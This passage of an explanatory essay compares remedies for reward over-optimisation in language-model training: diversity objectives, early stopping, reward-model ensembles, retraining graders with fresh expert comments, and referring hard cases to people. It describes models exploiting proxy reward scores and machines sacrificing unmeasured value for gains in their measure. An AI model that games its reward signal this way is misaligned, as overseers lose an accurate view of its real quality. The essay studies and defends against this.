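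The proposed remedy rewards varied responses instead of closeness to the starting model, so that the probabilities of responses match those implied by the reward model's scores. On its own, this made OPT-1.3B write nonsense. A version that rewards variety only among responses that are sufficiently likely under the starting model reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT.

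The mixture of wedding speeches showed that matching the split isn't always the right aim. But maximising a score will remove variety, so a developer who wants variety has to include it in the objective.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on distance worked like stopping early and did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance. Stopping early avoids the worst losses but does not change the peak in the true score, and finding that peak requires an outside check on quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more targeted limit, under which the machine may not change any attribute that its objective omits. In their model, every gain in the measure is then a real gain, but someone has to know which attributes the objective omits.

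Using several measures helps if their errors differ. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation. According to the title of one of the papers they cite, the method doesn't eliminate the problem, which makes sense if the models learn from similar data and make the same mistakes. In the clinic example, adding care to the target would solve the problem completely, but only because there are just two attributes.

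Fresh elicitation has the best experimental support. Ye and Benton periodically stopped training, collected the expert's written comments on the model's latest work, and used them to retrain the grader. This method achieved the full possible gain on both tasks, with a third as many expert judgements as direct training for stories and a tenth as many for research plans. With up to 20 times fewer judgements, it still achieved about 80 per cent of the gain for stories. The written comments mattered, since a story grader trained only on the expert's scores went wrong within 200 steps in every round. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the exact figures are uncertain.

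Repeated rounds have limits too. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds yields a gain proportional to log k, so going from two rounds to four helps as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from retraining. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, updates guarantee improvement only if the machine never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise its objective. New answers are also less useful if the system has already changed what people want, or if annotators have learned how to steer it.

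Some decisions may be better left to people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain in its measure, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once. A less drastic policy is to use the signal for routine choices and refer a case to people when separate measures disagree or the system has moved far from its training data. People with discretion can be biased or dishonest, as the Phoenix managers' figures show, so their decisions need independent checks too. None of these experiments compared a system that refers hard cases to people with one that doesn't, so the argument for referring them rests mainly on theory.
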